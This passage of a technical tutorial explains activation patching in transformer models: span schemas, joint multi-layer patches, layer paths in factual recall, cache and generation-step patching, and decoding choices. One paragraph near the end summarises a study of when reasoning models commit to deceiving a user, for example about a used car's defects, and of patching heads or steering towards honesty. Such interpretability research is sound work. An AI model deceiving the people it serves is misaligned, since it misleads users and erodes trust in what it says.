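where $e_{ij}$ is the same edge between tokens $i$ and $j$ of prompt $x$. To test the circuit on a particular prompt, they convert each span-level edge back into all its token-level edges.

A language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet three groups of five prompts, asked for a schema for each group, and then had it combine the three. Claude then applied the combined schema to all 15 prompts, with up to three attempts for each. An application was valid if it put every token into exactly one span and kept the spans in order. If Claude failed on 20% or more of the prompts, the process started again. For the full data set, they required at least 90% valid applications. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't reach the required level.

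Wording alone doesn't show which tokens the studied model relies on, so some versions of the schema also used saliency scores. A token's score is the length of the vector produced by multiplying its embedding by the gradient of the output metric. A softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and a token counts as important if its share exceeds $1/n$ in a prompt of $n$ tokens. Claude received the examples with their important tokens marked, along with instructions to give a token its own span if it was important in many examples.

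Haklay and colleagues then removed everything outside each circuit and measured faithfulness, mainly as the share of prompts on which the circuit predicted the same token as the full model. On the year task, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as circuits without positions but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. They were also much smaller on the name task, where the full graph has about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B. Some of this reduction is automatic, because a circuit without positions has to include each selected edge at every position, which is the imprecision PEAP is meant to remove.

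Schemas written with saliency scores worked about as well as human-written ones. However, the main results use the most valid of three attempts, and validity varied considerably between attempts. For one version of the name task in GPT-2 small, the three attempts without saliency scores produced schemas that could be validly applied to 48%, 92% and 89% of prompts.

### How matching errors appear in the results

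An off-by-one error often comes from an extra token, such as a start-of-text marker in only one of the runs. If a sweep shows effects before the first difference between the prompts, where the two runs should be identical, the positions are probably misaligned. This check won't catch the error in the White House example, because the misalignment begins inside the name. For that kind of error, the experimenter can compare prompt pairs that have equal token counts with pairs that don't. If recovery is high for the equal pairs and drops sharply for the unequal ones, the alignment rule is the likely cause.

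Even a correctly matched state can carry the wrong positional information. GPT-2 adds a position vector to each token's embedding, so a state patched from position 3 into position 4 still contains part of the signal for position 3. Llama and Qwen models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. If the experimenter patches a residual vector, the model computes its key with the rotation for the recipient position. A key copied from the donor's cache usually keeps the donor's rotation, so the model computes attention as if the token were still at its old position.

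To test for this, the experimenter can add a few neutral words to the start of the recipient prompt and use the longer version as the donor. Both prompts have the same meaning, so a well-matched patch should hardly change the answer. If the patch does more damage as more words are added, the cause is probably positional information.

Spans that mix roles can hide effects even when every boundary is correct. The correct name comes first in half of the name task's prompts and second in the other half. Haklay and colleagues analysed the two orders separately, because a schema for both would have to put the two names in one span. One of Claude's schemas did have "Jason and Crystal" as a single span. The two names can have opposite effects on the logit difference, so their scores may cancel when added. Patching the whole span could also change the answer without showing which name was responsible,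 whereas patching each name separately would show which one was.

In the year task, for example, Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span when it had no saliency scores, while the human schema separated the first two digits from the last two. Small circuits from Claude's schema were less faithful, but larger ones did better than those from the schema made with saliency scores.

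### How much the recipient position matters

Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation*, tested the choice of recipient position directly. They compressed an instruction, such as a request for a country's capital, into one vector. The vector was a weighted sum of the tokens' states in layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with weights assigned by a small trained network. They then ran the model on a prompt containing only the country and a placeholder token, and overwrote the placeholder's state in layer 2 with the vector. Accuracy was 85.4%, compared with 86.9% for the full instruction and 34.0% for the placeholder without a patch.

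They then varied the placeholder and the patched position. The choice of placeholder made little difference as long as it was neutral and always formed a single token. But accuracy fell consistently as the patch moved away from the placeholder, towards either the start of the text or the answer. Distance may not be the only reason, because a patch elsewhere can overwrite tokens the model needs, such as formatting tokens or the name of the country. Patching at a neutral placeholder helps avoid this.

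Donor positions can be just as fragile. Ardoin and colleagues also built a vector by hand for the capitals task, giving extra weight to the tokens for "capital" and "city" and to the final token. It reached 85.1% accuracy in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but about 5.9% in the instruction-tuned version with its chat format. Because the model and the format changed together, we can't attribute the drop to position alone, but Ardoin and colleagues warn that the vector's construction depends on wording, tokenization, patch position and scaling.

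## Patching several prompt positions together

A joint patch follows the same steps as the Louvre patch, except that the experimenter saves several activations from the donor run and writes them all into one recipient run. Choosing the sites is harder, because a patch in one layer can erase the effect of a patch in another, and even a short prompt has far more sets of positions than anyone can test.

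### The procedure

In this pseudocode, `sites` lists the positions to patch after each layer, and `match` is the alignment rule that maps each position to its donor position.

```
saved    = activations at the matched sites in run(donor_prompt)
baseline = run(recipient_prompt)

x = embed(recipient_prompt)
for layer in 1 ... last_layer:
    x = layer(x)                        # recompute every position
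    for p in sites[layer]:
        x[p] = saved[layer][match(p)]   # overwrite the chosen ones
patched = predict(x[last_position])
```

The loop follows the model's order of computation, so each activation outside the patched set can change in response to patches at earlier layers. The saved activations stay fixed because they all come from one unpatched donor run. For example, the vector written in after layer 20 is the same whatever the experimenter patched after layer 10.

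### How a later patch erases an earlier one

Suppose a run patches position 2 after layer 10 and again after layer 20. After layer 20, position 2 holds the donor's vector with or without the lower patch. The lower patch can therefore affect the answer only through later positions that attend to position 2 in layers 11 to 20. If the patched position is the last in the prompt, there are no later positions yet, so the lower patch has no effect on the next token. Running the upper patch alone shows how much of the result it produces by itself.

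Patches at different positions in the same layer never overwrite each other, but patches in different layers can interfere even when the positions differ. If an experimenter patches position 2 after layer 10 and position 4 after layer 15, the second patch removes whatever position 4 copied from position 2 in layers 11 to 15.

Outputs of attention heads and MLPs behave differently because the model adds them to the residual stream. Patching a second, later component leaves the first patch's contribution in place, but it fixes the later component's output, which then no longer depends on the first patch.

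A patch can also replace only part of a residual vector, so that the rest still carries forward the effects of patches at lower layers. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, replaced learned subspaces, or sets of directions within the vector, at the subject's token. They wanted the model to classify Amsterdam as a country when the donor subject was Australia, but still place it in the Netherlands. Patching a few adjacent layers, with a separate subspace for each, balanced these aims better than patching one layer.

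### One layer, all layers or the cache

A patch in a single layer can come too late to transfer a position's full effect. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examines how a model's earlier "yes" or "no" affects its next answers. It patched the first token of that answer from a donor conversation containing "yes" into a recipient conversation containing "no", at 13 layers in turn. Patching at the embedding transferred the whole effect, but patching in higher layers transferred less, because later positions had already received information from the recipient's answer. A low score in a high layer therefore doesn't show that the position is unimportant.

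Patching the position in every layer, starting with the embedding, avoids this problem. Later positions get information from an earlier one only through its keys and values, so replacing those in every layer has the same effect on them as replacing all its residual vectors. But if the experimenter changes the key-value cache only after prefill, the other prompt positions keep the information they have already copied from the recipient's entries.

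*KV-Cache Patching* (2026) exchanges caches between a fine-tuned model and its base model and leaves everything else unchanged. Some layers of the Qwen3.5 models store a fixed-size state that summarises all earlier tokens, along with a record of the last few inputs, rather than a separate entry for each position. The experimenter has to copy that state as a whole and so can't patch selected positions in those layers.

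Keys and values can also be patched separately where they have separate entries. *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives* (2026) compares patching donor keys, donor values and both together for eight spans in each of 32 prompts, at one layer of a small Qwen model. With one unpatched control, this takes 25 runs per prompt, or 800 in total.

The effects of keys and values are harder to separate across several layers, because changing the keys in one layer changes the attention there, which changes the values computed in higher layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) therefore swaps the keys of two positions from a chosen layer upwards and restores the original values.

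### Search designs and their cost

Twenty positions have 1,048,576 subsets, including the empty one. At ten runs a second, testing them all would take about 29 hours for a single layer and prompt pair. The table compares designs that need fewer runs for one layer. The run counts exclude the two unpatched runs, and the window width, block size and final set size are examples.

| Design | What the experimenter patches | Runs for 20 positions |
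|---|---|---|
| Whole span | All 20 positions | 1 |
| Leave-one-in | Each position alone | 20 |
| Leave-one-out | All positions but one, for each position in turn | 20 |
| Sliding window | Every group of 4 adjacent positions | 17 |
| Blocks | 4 blocks of 5, then each position in the strongest block | 9 |
| Greedy growth | The current set plus each remaining candidate, up to 5 positions | 90 |
| Greedy pruning | The current set minus each member, from 20 down to 5 positions | 195 |
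| Gradient screening | Every combination of the 5 positions with the highest estimates | 31, plus three passes for the estimates |
| Exhaustive search | Every subset | 1,048,576 |

Patching the whole span is a sensible first step. If it has no effect, the information is probably elsewhere, although positions with opposite effects can cancel out.

Leave-one-in is the ordinary sweep. If the span contains every position at which the two runs differ, leaving one position out of a denoising patch creates the same state as noising that position in the donor run. Leave-one-out therefore detects positions that work only together but misses a fact stated twice, just as noising does. Using both designs takes 40 runs and covers both directions of patching. They work the same way on latent reasoning steps.

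Patching with a sliding window can find a combination of positions only if they all fit inside the window. For example, a window four tokens wide can't cover two names that are ten tokens apart.

Greedy growth fails in the earlier Nobel example because neither word helps alone, so the first round gives no reason to choose either. Pruning would keep both words. However, when either of two positions suffices, pruning discards one, and the final set does not show that the discarded position mattered. Repeating the search without the positions already found can reveal it.

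Running a search from several starting points also helps. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a search for small sets of components that are sufficient for a prediction at one position. The search succeeded for 89% of predictions when it started from components already identified as required, and for 85% when it started from a random set of the same size. The median size of the sets it found was six in both cases, but the random start took about 50% more work. Such a search can miss smaller sets, so the sizes it finds are upper bounds on the minimum size.

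Sites chosen greedily are not always patched together. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) builds a list by repeatedly adding the site that recovers the most examples not yet recovered by the sites already on it. Each patch runs alone, so a list of fifty sites gives each example fifty separate chances to be recovered.

### Random sets and gradient estimates

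We can also patch random sets of positions. To estimate the effect of one position, we take the average effect of the sets that contain it and subtract the average effect of the sets that don't. If these averages are 0.55 and 0.40, the estimate is 0.15. The same few hundred runs provide estimates for all 20 positions.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if the sites don't interact. If they do, it averages a site's effect over many backgrounds, which can be useful. Suppose each set includes each position with probability 0.5, and recovering the answer requires patching both of two positions. Sets with the first position recover the answer half the time, and sets without it never do, so the estimate is 0.5. If either position suffices, the averages are 1 and 0.5, and the estimate is again 0.5. The estimates therefore identify the positions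 in both cases but can't distinguish between the cases.

Gradient screening is useful when there are too many sites to patch individually. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B. They rank the sites with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of each patch, then run real patches from the top of the list. This reveals sites that the estimates overrated, but not sites that were ranked too low to be tested.

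Two kinds of error often cause such omissions. The first occurs when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. A small change in the key then barely changes the weight, so the gradient is close to zero even if swapping the whole key would have a large effect. The second occurs when a site affects the output both directly and through later components, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small mistake in estimating one of them can then bring the estimated total close to zero. Kramár and colleagues correct the first error by recalculating the attention weights. For the second, they repeat the backward pass, each time setting the gradient through a different layer to zero. They then patch random sets of the remaining sites to calculate an upper limit on any effect they could have missed.

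For whole layers or windows of layers, they suggest ordinary patching instead. If that takes too many runs, they recommend blocks for a single prompt pair and random sets for a large collection of prompts.

Screening can also be followed by pruning. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) used gradients to choose a promising part of the network, then pruned its connections. This was 46% faster than their baseline algorithms and produced equally faithful circuits. On the name task, it kept heads that work with other heads, whereas screening alone removed them when the circuit had to be very small. Screening has to keep plenty of components here, because pruning can't restore any that were discarded.

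### Patching groups of positions

Grouping positions by role keeps the number of runs low without assuming that the important positions are adjacent. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares a base model with a fine-tuned version of it as they judge whether a human or an AI wrote a text. It swaps the two models' states at 12 layers between 2 and 32, either at all positions or only in the instruction before the text, in the text itself, or after the text.

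From layer 12 onwards, patching the states after the text transferred the difference between the models. In the lower layers, patching all positions together had the clearest effect. At layers 6 to 10, patching fine-tuned states into the base model at the instruction alone transferred 34% to 48% of the difference, and patching the positions after the text transferred about as much. Patching only one of these groups would have missed much of the difference at those layers, and a sweep limited to higher layers would have shown an effect only at the end of the prompt.

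*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) runs a more selective test, on prompts in which a row of meaningless filler tokens, such as dots, precedes the answer. For sums of two recalled numbers, patching in the donor's cache entries for the whole filler region moved the donor's answer from rank 88 to rank 18 among the model's predictions. Patching only 12 positions, chosen because the first number was often readable there, raised it by 65 places, and patching the other 41 raised it by 12. The second patch is an important check because a large gain from the 12 positions wouldn't by itself rule out an equally large gain from the rest. The two gains add up to more than the 70 places gained by patching the whole region, but ranks are too uneven a scale for such a small excess to be evidence of redundancy.

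In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) patched connections between positions in Gemma-2 2B. Their prompts contained several worked examples, such as countries with their capitals, followed by a new country. To block a connection from position A to position B, they replaced A's keys and values in every layer and head when computing B's attention, and left them unchanged for all other positions. The replacements came from a prompt of the same length with random words in place of the countries and capitals.

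They first kept only the connections from each example's input to its output, and from the outputs and the new input to the final separator. These connections gave at least 85% of the full model's accuracy on three of five tasks, but less than 60% on the capitals task and a capitalisation task. They then added the missing connections in five groups, one group at a time. Connections between the inputs of different examples, and between their outputs, helped most. With ten examples in the prompt, the final circuits reached at least 90% of the full model's accuracy on every task, and the same circuits did so in the 9B and 27B versions of the model. Adding one group at a time saves many runs, but it can overlook two groups that help only in combination.

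### Sliding windows over layers

Windows can also cover adjacent layers at a fixed position. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda found high peaks with such windows when they compared them directly with single-layer patches. For a five-layer window centred on layer 4, for example, they added the separate effects of patching layers 2 to 6, then compared the total with the effect of patching those layers in one run. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the ratio of the joint peak to the summed peak was highest for five-layer windows and fell to 1.59 for ten-layer windows. With other combinations of metric and corruption, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak, so the shape of the probability scale can't fully explain the difference.

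Zhang and Nanda offer two possible reasons. When they restore one MLP output, the neighbouring MLPs still compute from corrupted states and add corrupted information, whereas patching a window replaces their outputs too. Alternatively, several layers may together perform a step that none can perform alone. Their comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations. They recommend trying single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small.

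*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) studies models that read values from bar charts. It patches token states in windows of two and four layers and treats a larger effect as accumulated recovery, not as evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing. If the patches replace the whole residual vector at one position, the top patch overwrites the effects of the lower ones at that position. Any recovery beyond what the top patch produces alone must then come from later positions that read the patched states at the lower layers.

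### Layer paths in factual recall

Patching a window of layers assumes that the important layers are adjacent. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, published in June 2026 by Hail Hochman, Natalie Shapira and Yoav Goldberg, drops that assumption. They patched the whole span of an entity's name across many layers and searched for a small set of layers that could still produce the right answer. They tested 2,000 factual prompts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers).

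Their method uses two operations. The first, *lock*, copies the entity's state after layer $l$ into all higher layers:

$$h_e^{(l+k)} \leftarrow h_e^{(l)} \quad \text{for all } k > 0,$$

where $e$ stands for the entity's positions. If the answer survives, the entity needs no further processing after layer $l$.

The second operation, *isolate*, lets only a chosen path of layers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ process the entity. The other layers below $\alpha_k$ receive states from a donor run about a different entity:

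$$\text{input to layer } l = \begin{cases} \text{the original entity's embedding} & \text{if } l = \alpha_1, \\ \text{the output of layer } \alpha_{i-1} & \text{if } l = \alpha_i \text{ and } i > 1, \\ \text{the donor entity's state} & \text{for any other } l < \alpha_k. \end{cases}$$

For example, the recipient prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German", and the donor prompt is about Bill Gates's mother tongue, with the answer "English". Hochman and colleagues number the layers from 0.

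1. They lock Merkel's state after each layer in turn. Layer 9 is the earliest at which the model still answers "German".
2. They feed Merkel's embedding straight into a higher layer and give the layers it skips the states for Gates. With a jump to layer 5 the model answers "English", so the jump fails. Layer 4 is the highest layer at which the answer stays "German".
3. They feed the output of layer 4 into a higher layer. The longest successful jump leads to layer 8, with Gates's states in layers 5 to 7.
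4. They continue until locking the output of the last layer in the path preserves the answer, or until the path reaches layer 9.

A jump has to pass two runs. In one, the layers above the path compute normally. In the other, the experimenters also lock the entity after layer 9. If they try the highest layer first, the jumps to layers 4 and 8 take eight attempts, or 16 runs, whereas ten layers have 1,024 possible subsets.

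They repeated the search to find alternative paths, using the model's last layer as the limit and omitting the second run. The table gives the averages. Path length includes the embedding.

| | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Layer at which the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

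LLaMA skipped at least one layer in 33.1% of its primary paths, and Qwen in 78.6%. The term "non-contiguous" in the title therefore describes Qwen better than LLaMA, which used every layer up to the end of the path in two thirds of cases. The averages for the primary paths are consistent if skip size means the total number of layers skipped in a path. In that case, LLaMA's paths use an average of about 4.9 of the 5.6 available layers, and Qwen's about 7.0 of 9.0. The Merkel path skips seven layers, so it is much sparser than usual.

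The search found a path different from the primary one for 80.1% of LLaMA's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. In about a third of prompts, the beginning of one path also worked with the end of the other.

The entity's final state often wasn't enough to produce the right answer. When Hochman and colleagues wrote it into all higher layers but put the donor entity's states in every layer below, the answer was wrong for 44.5% of LLaMA's primary paths and 56.05% of Qwen's. Later tokens evidently also needed to read the entity's earlier states, which a patch at the final layer alone would have missed.

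### Do the alternative paths show redundancy?

The greedy search confirms each working path with real runs, and a more thorough search could only find more. For many facts, then, more than one sequence of layers can lead to the right answer under these interventions.

The search is weaker evidence that each path is minimal, meaning that no layer can be removed. It tests jumps from the current end of the path but never tries removing an earlier layer after adding later ones. A path through layers 4, 8 and 12 might still work without layer 4, even though a path through layer 8 alone had failed. Removing each layer in turn from the finished path would check this with a few more runs.

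A skipped layer may still have contributed to the original answer. Like a flip rate, the test measures only whether the top answer changes, so a layer that supplied most of the lead counts as unnecessary if "German" stays ahead without it. Many small contributions would then look like several interchangeable paths. Measuring the logit difference for each path would show how much of the original lead that path preserves.

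The depth of the alternative paths depends partly on the method. Each step takes the longest possible jump, so raising the limit to the last layer favours deeper paths. Hochman and colleagues also replaced the donor states in skipped layers with the entity's own state from the most recent path layer. Average path lengths hardly changed, so it is unlikely that conflicting donor information is why several layers were needed. But the alternative paths ended deeper, on average at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93 in LLaMA and at 20.87 instead of 18.06 in Qwen.

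An alternative path counts as different even if only one layer differs from the primary path. The averages suggest that usually more than one layer differs, but two overlapping paths may both depend on a layer they share. Pairs of paths that share no layers would be stronger evidence of redundancy if each path preserves most of the logit difference. Even such a pair wouldn't show that the model uses both paths in an ordinary run, and Hochman and colleagues say the deeper paths may be remnants of training.

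## Patching across generation steps

When a model generates text, a patch can affect the answer in two ways. Later positions can attend to the altered state through the key-value cache, and the patch can also change the next token, which then becomes part of the input. An experimenter must therefore choose which steps to patch, what text the model receives afterwards, and how to select each token.

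### How the runs come apart

Suppose the model writes out its working for the problem about Ann's apples as "3 + 4 = 7, 7 × 2 = 14". In the donor run, where she buys 6 instead of 4, it writes "3 + 6 = 9, 9 × 2 = 18". The experimenter patches the donor's state at the first equals sign into the recipient run, which then continues with "9" instead of "7". If the recipient run ends with 18, we don't know whether the later steps used the patched state or just the written "9", as they would if somebody had typed it in.

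Matching positions also becomes harder. Once one run uses an extra token or a different phrase, step 6 in the donor run no longer has the same role as step 6 in the recipient run, so copying by step number repeats the White House error.

If both runs start from the same prompt, their states are identical until the first token that differs, so a patch before that token overwrites each vector with itself. If the answer changes after such a patch, the change must have another cause, such as a new random sample or a bug.

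### Choosing the steps

The table compares four timings for a patch to the residual stream after layer $L$. In every case, the patched positions keep their own cache entries in layers 1 to $L$.

| Timing | What the patch overwrites | What the cache holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill only | Chosen prompt positions, once | Altered entries above layer $L$ at those positions and at later prompt positions that read them |
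| One generation step | The newest position, once | The original prompt entries and one new position with altered entries above layer $L$ |
| Window of steps | The newest position at each of several steps | The original prompt entries and several altered positions in a row |
| Every step | Every new position | The original prompt entries, with every new position altered above layer $L$ |

A prefill-only patch tests what the model has computed before it generates any text. Patching a single step tests whether the state at that step matters while the rest of the context stays intact. Patching a window also covers the next few steps, where the model could otherwise recompute the original value. Patching every step shows whether sustained control can produce the output, but not when the model uses the information. Over a long window, the donor's states also come to reflect text that isn't in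 the recipient run.

Much of the evidence on timing comes from activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations instead of copying them from a donor run. In *What's the plan?* (2026), steering a single position before the second line of a couplet changed the rhyme the model wrote several tokens later. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the tested models, but steering at the line break that followed worked in only some.

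Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered a short span that began at the last prompt token, sometimes only that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and did less damage to the models' general abilities. The steering also influenced the format of final answers that came after a stretch of reasoning. They also prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token's vector can alter an attention head's output exactly as an added prompt token would. The proof covers one layer with the rest of the context fixed, so it doesn't show that the two changes are equivalent in a whole model.

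*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the hidden states of the first few generated tokens to predict whether steering will succeed, with an F1 score of about 0.7 on concepts outside the training data.

Interventions repeated at every generation step can build up. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) explain in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that a vector added at each step affects higher layers and later tokens, where more vectors are then added. They instead change the cached keys and values once, after prefill. This change doesn't compound across layers, because the model never recomputes those entries. But it comes too late to affect the first new token, because prefill has already produced that token's scores. They therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, to the end of the prompt, so that the model reads the changed entry before it starts to answer.

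After a patch, a model's output can also depend on whether generation uses the cache. In ordinary runs, Qasim and colleagues generated 30 tokens with each of six models and got identical tokens whether they used the cache or recomputed the whole sequence at every step. In a patched run, recomputing the sequence from its tokens erases the patched state unless the code reapplies the patch at the same position in every pass.

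### A hook that stays active

A hook runs on every forward pass, and generation makes a new pass for each token, so a patch meant only for the prefill can also change later steps. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) describes this problem in a study of whether Qwen3 models obey instructions such as "no commas". The experiment saves the output of one component in one layer for the whole prompt, writes it into the prefill of another run and lets the model generate a full response. If the hook stayed active after the prefill, it would also write the cached prompt state onto every new token, patching each step with states from the wrong positions.

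Senthil Kumar's hook prevents this by checking the length of its input. In simplified form:

```
def patch_hook(output):
    length = output.shape[1]          # positions in this pass
    if length == 1:                   # generation step: change nothing
        return output
    n = min(length, saved.shape[1])
    output[:, :n, :] = saved[:, :n, :]
    return output
```

Without the check, `n` would be 1 at each generation step, and this hook would replace every new token's output with that of the first prompt token. The check can fail if the software splits a long prompt into several passes or processes several new tokens at once. Testing the absolute position of each token is safer. The experimenter can also patch a run with its own saved activations. The response should stay the same, but it will usually change if the hook stays active by mistake.

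A working hook doesn't guarantee that the patch transfers anything. Senthil Kumar copied states between runs with the model's thinking mode on and off, in cases where only one of them obeyed the instruction. Averaged over layers, the patches restored compliance in 32% to 58% of cases for exact local rules, such as avoiding commas, depending on model size. For rules that need planning, such as a minimum word count, they restored it in 14% to 40%. Senthil Kumar suggests that the information needed for exact rules is more often available in the prefill, and that planning rules depend more on computation during the written reasoning, which a prefill patch can't recover.

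The prompts shown in the study make this interpretation doubtful. They are identical except that the version with thinking off ends with an extra, empty thinking block. Earlier positions can't depend on that block, and the patch covers only positions that both versions share. The patch should therefore change nothing, apart from rounding differences.

The results look like those of an empty patch. In the 4B model, the restoration rate for planning rules was 40.0% whether the patch replaced attention outputs, MLP outputs or whole residual vectors. Regenerating the failed responses without a patch would show how many pass anyway.

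### Teacher forcing or free generation

In teacher forcing, the experimenter feeds the model a fixed continuation after the patch and records the probability of each token in it, which shows whether the patch makes that continuation more likely. The patched and unpatched runs use the same text, so their positions remain comparable and any difference between them comes from the internal states. In free generation, the model continues from its own tokens, which shows what it would write after the patch, but the result also includes the effects of any change in the text.

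Forcing a single token can separate the two routes in Ann's problem. After patching at the equals sign, the experimenter forces the original "7" and lets the model continue. If it still answers 18, it has used the patched state in the cache. The experimenter can also force "9" without any patch. If the model then answers 18, the written number is enough by itself to produce that answer. However, the model may instead correct the 9, since 3 + 4 is 7.

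Forced pairs are easiest to compare when they differ in only one token. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) gives a model a correct and an incorrect one-token answer to the same question and compares the model's states layer by layer. Behaviours such as refusing a request or writing in verse extend over many tokens, so *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) contrasts whole responses to choose which components to steer.

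In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) used both teacher forcing and free generation to study when reasoning models commit to deceiving someone, for example about a used car's defects. They looked for sentences after which deception became much more likely, then patched a small set of attention heads across the whole sentence with activations from an honest continuation. When they forced the deceptive sentence, its average probability per token fell by 45.5% to 75.4%, depending on the model. This is a large effect, since halving the probability of each token makes a 20-token sentence about a million times less likely. However, this measures only one wording, and the model could tell the same lie in another.

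In a free-generation experiment, Merrill and Srivastava steered one 7B model towards honesty for the first 50 tokens and then let it continue without steering. The deception rate fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They call this a lower bound on what stronger steering could achieve, because the model can commit to deception again once the steering stops. The free and forced experiments also used different interventions, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to free generation alone.

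*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) also treats steering at one token as a limited approximation of how a model reaches an answer, and extends its tests to longer stretches of generation.

### Greedy or sampled decoding

In greedy decoding, the model always takes the token with the highest score, so comparing one patched run with one unpatched run shows whether the patch changes the model's preferred continuation. But a tiny change can alter all the text that follows if two tokens have nearly equal scores, while a much larger change may leave the text the same. Greedy runs aren't always reproducible either. Senthil Kumar repeated them with different random seeds, which greedy decoding doesn't use, and the measured effect of thinking mode still varied by up to 0.55 percentage points.

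Sampling shows how a patch changes the probability of each kind of answer, but it takes many continuations per prompt. Sampling and greedy decoding can disagree about small effects. On a set of maths word problems, Belitsky and colleagues found that their cache edit raised accuracy in four of six models with greedy decoding but in only one with sampling. None of these changes exceeded 1.4 percentage points, so they may all be noise.

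Matched seeds reduce the noise by giving the patched and unpatched runs the same random draws. Setting the same seed in both runs is not always enough, since many samplers use one random number to choose from the whole list of tokens, and a small shift in probabilities can then select an unrelated token. The Gumbel-max trick instead draws a separate noise value for every possible token:

$$y_t = \arg\max_v \left(\ell_{t,v} + g_{t,v}\right),$$

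where $\ell_{t,v}$ is the logit of token $v$ at step $t$ (divided by the sampling temperature) and $g_{t,v}$ is its noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. For example, let "7" have a logit of 1.0 and noise of 0.3, and "9" a logit of 0.5 and noise of 0.1. The model writes "7", because 1.3 is greater than 0.6. With the same noise, a patch that raises only the logit of "9" changes the token if it adds more than 0.7.

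*Gumbel Machine* (2026) records sampling noise and replays it after changing the prompt, to produce a similar piece of student writing that would earn a different score. If the original noise wasn't saved, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers noise values that fit an existing text, then generates the text again under an intervention. This shows how one particular text would have turned out if the intervention had been the only change, which is a narrower result than ordinary sampling gives. After the two texts diverge, the noise still matches at each step but the contexts differ, so the runs become harder to compare.

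### Patching between true and false continuations

In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (April 2026) combined free generation, several patch timings and a same-prompt design to study hallucination, the production of plausible but false text. Akarlar tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model, on 61 prompts, including questions about capitals, false premises such as "Since the Amazon River flows through Europe," and invented theories and people.

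Akarlar sampled 20 continuations per prompt and searched them for words that marked a correct or a hallucinated answer. For 27 prompts, at least two continuations were correct and at least two hallucinated. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, the model sometimes wrote the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", and sometimes "Yangon". A strength of the design is that donor and recipient share the same prompt, which removes differences in wording.

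The patching experiments used eight of the 27 prompts, with three trials each, for 24 trials per condition. Each patch replaced the residual vector at the newest position in one layer, and the model then generated freely. Correction patches inserted states from a correct run into a hallucinated one, and corruption patches did the reverse. Step 0 is the prefill, and step 1 is the pass that processes the first generated token.

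| Patch | Correction | Corruption |
|---|---|---|
| One layer at step 1, best of 28 layers | 33.3% (layer 24) | 87.5% (layer 20) |
| One layer at step 1, average of 28 layers | 16.0% | 68.5% |
| Layer 20, one step from 0 to 4 | Peak of 29.2% at step 1 | 58% to 67% |
| Layer 20, window of one step | 12.5% | 58.3% |
| Layer 20, window of four steps | 33.3% | 75.0% |

Correction worked best at layer 24, where 33.3% of the patched runs were corrected, 54.2% still hallucinated, and 12.5% gave an answer that was neither clearly correct nor clearly false. Akarlar compared this correction rate with three controls. Patching in a correct state from a different prompt corrected 12.5% of runs, as did patching in a state from another hallucinated run on the same prompt. New samples without a patch were correct 10.4% of the time.

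All the windows began at step 1. As they grew from one step to four, correction rose from 12.5% to 33.3%, or from three successes to eight, which may be too few to show that longer windows work better. The one-step window also repeats a condition from the other two sweeps, where the correction rates were 20.8% and 29.2%. In the corruption direction, the same condition gave 87.5% in the layer sweep and 58.3% in the window sweep.

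### An attractor, or the words already written?

Akarlar interprets the results as evidence of an attractor, a region of the model's state space that draws in nearby states. On this view, a single perturbation can move the model into the hallucination region, but moving it out takes sustained intervention. In the study's measurements, runs patched in the corruption direction ended in a false answer more often than runs patched in the correction direction ended in a correct one.

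Even that asymmetry is hard to attribute to the patches, because all three controls cover only the correction direction. Without patching, 297 of 540 continuations (55%) for the 27 prompts were hallucinated and 175 (32%) were correct. For the eight patched prompts, only 10.4% of the unpatched answers were correct, so their unpatched hallucination rate may have been well above 55%. Many of the apparent corruptions could therefore be false answers the model would have given anyway.

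The step sweep strengthens this suspicion. At step 0 the two runs have processed only the same prompt, so the patch changes nothing, yet the corruption rate was about as high as at later steps. Some patches at step 1 may also have changed nothing. Akarlar's two sample continuations of the Amazon prompt both begin with "it", so the two runs' states would still be identical when the model reads that word.

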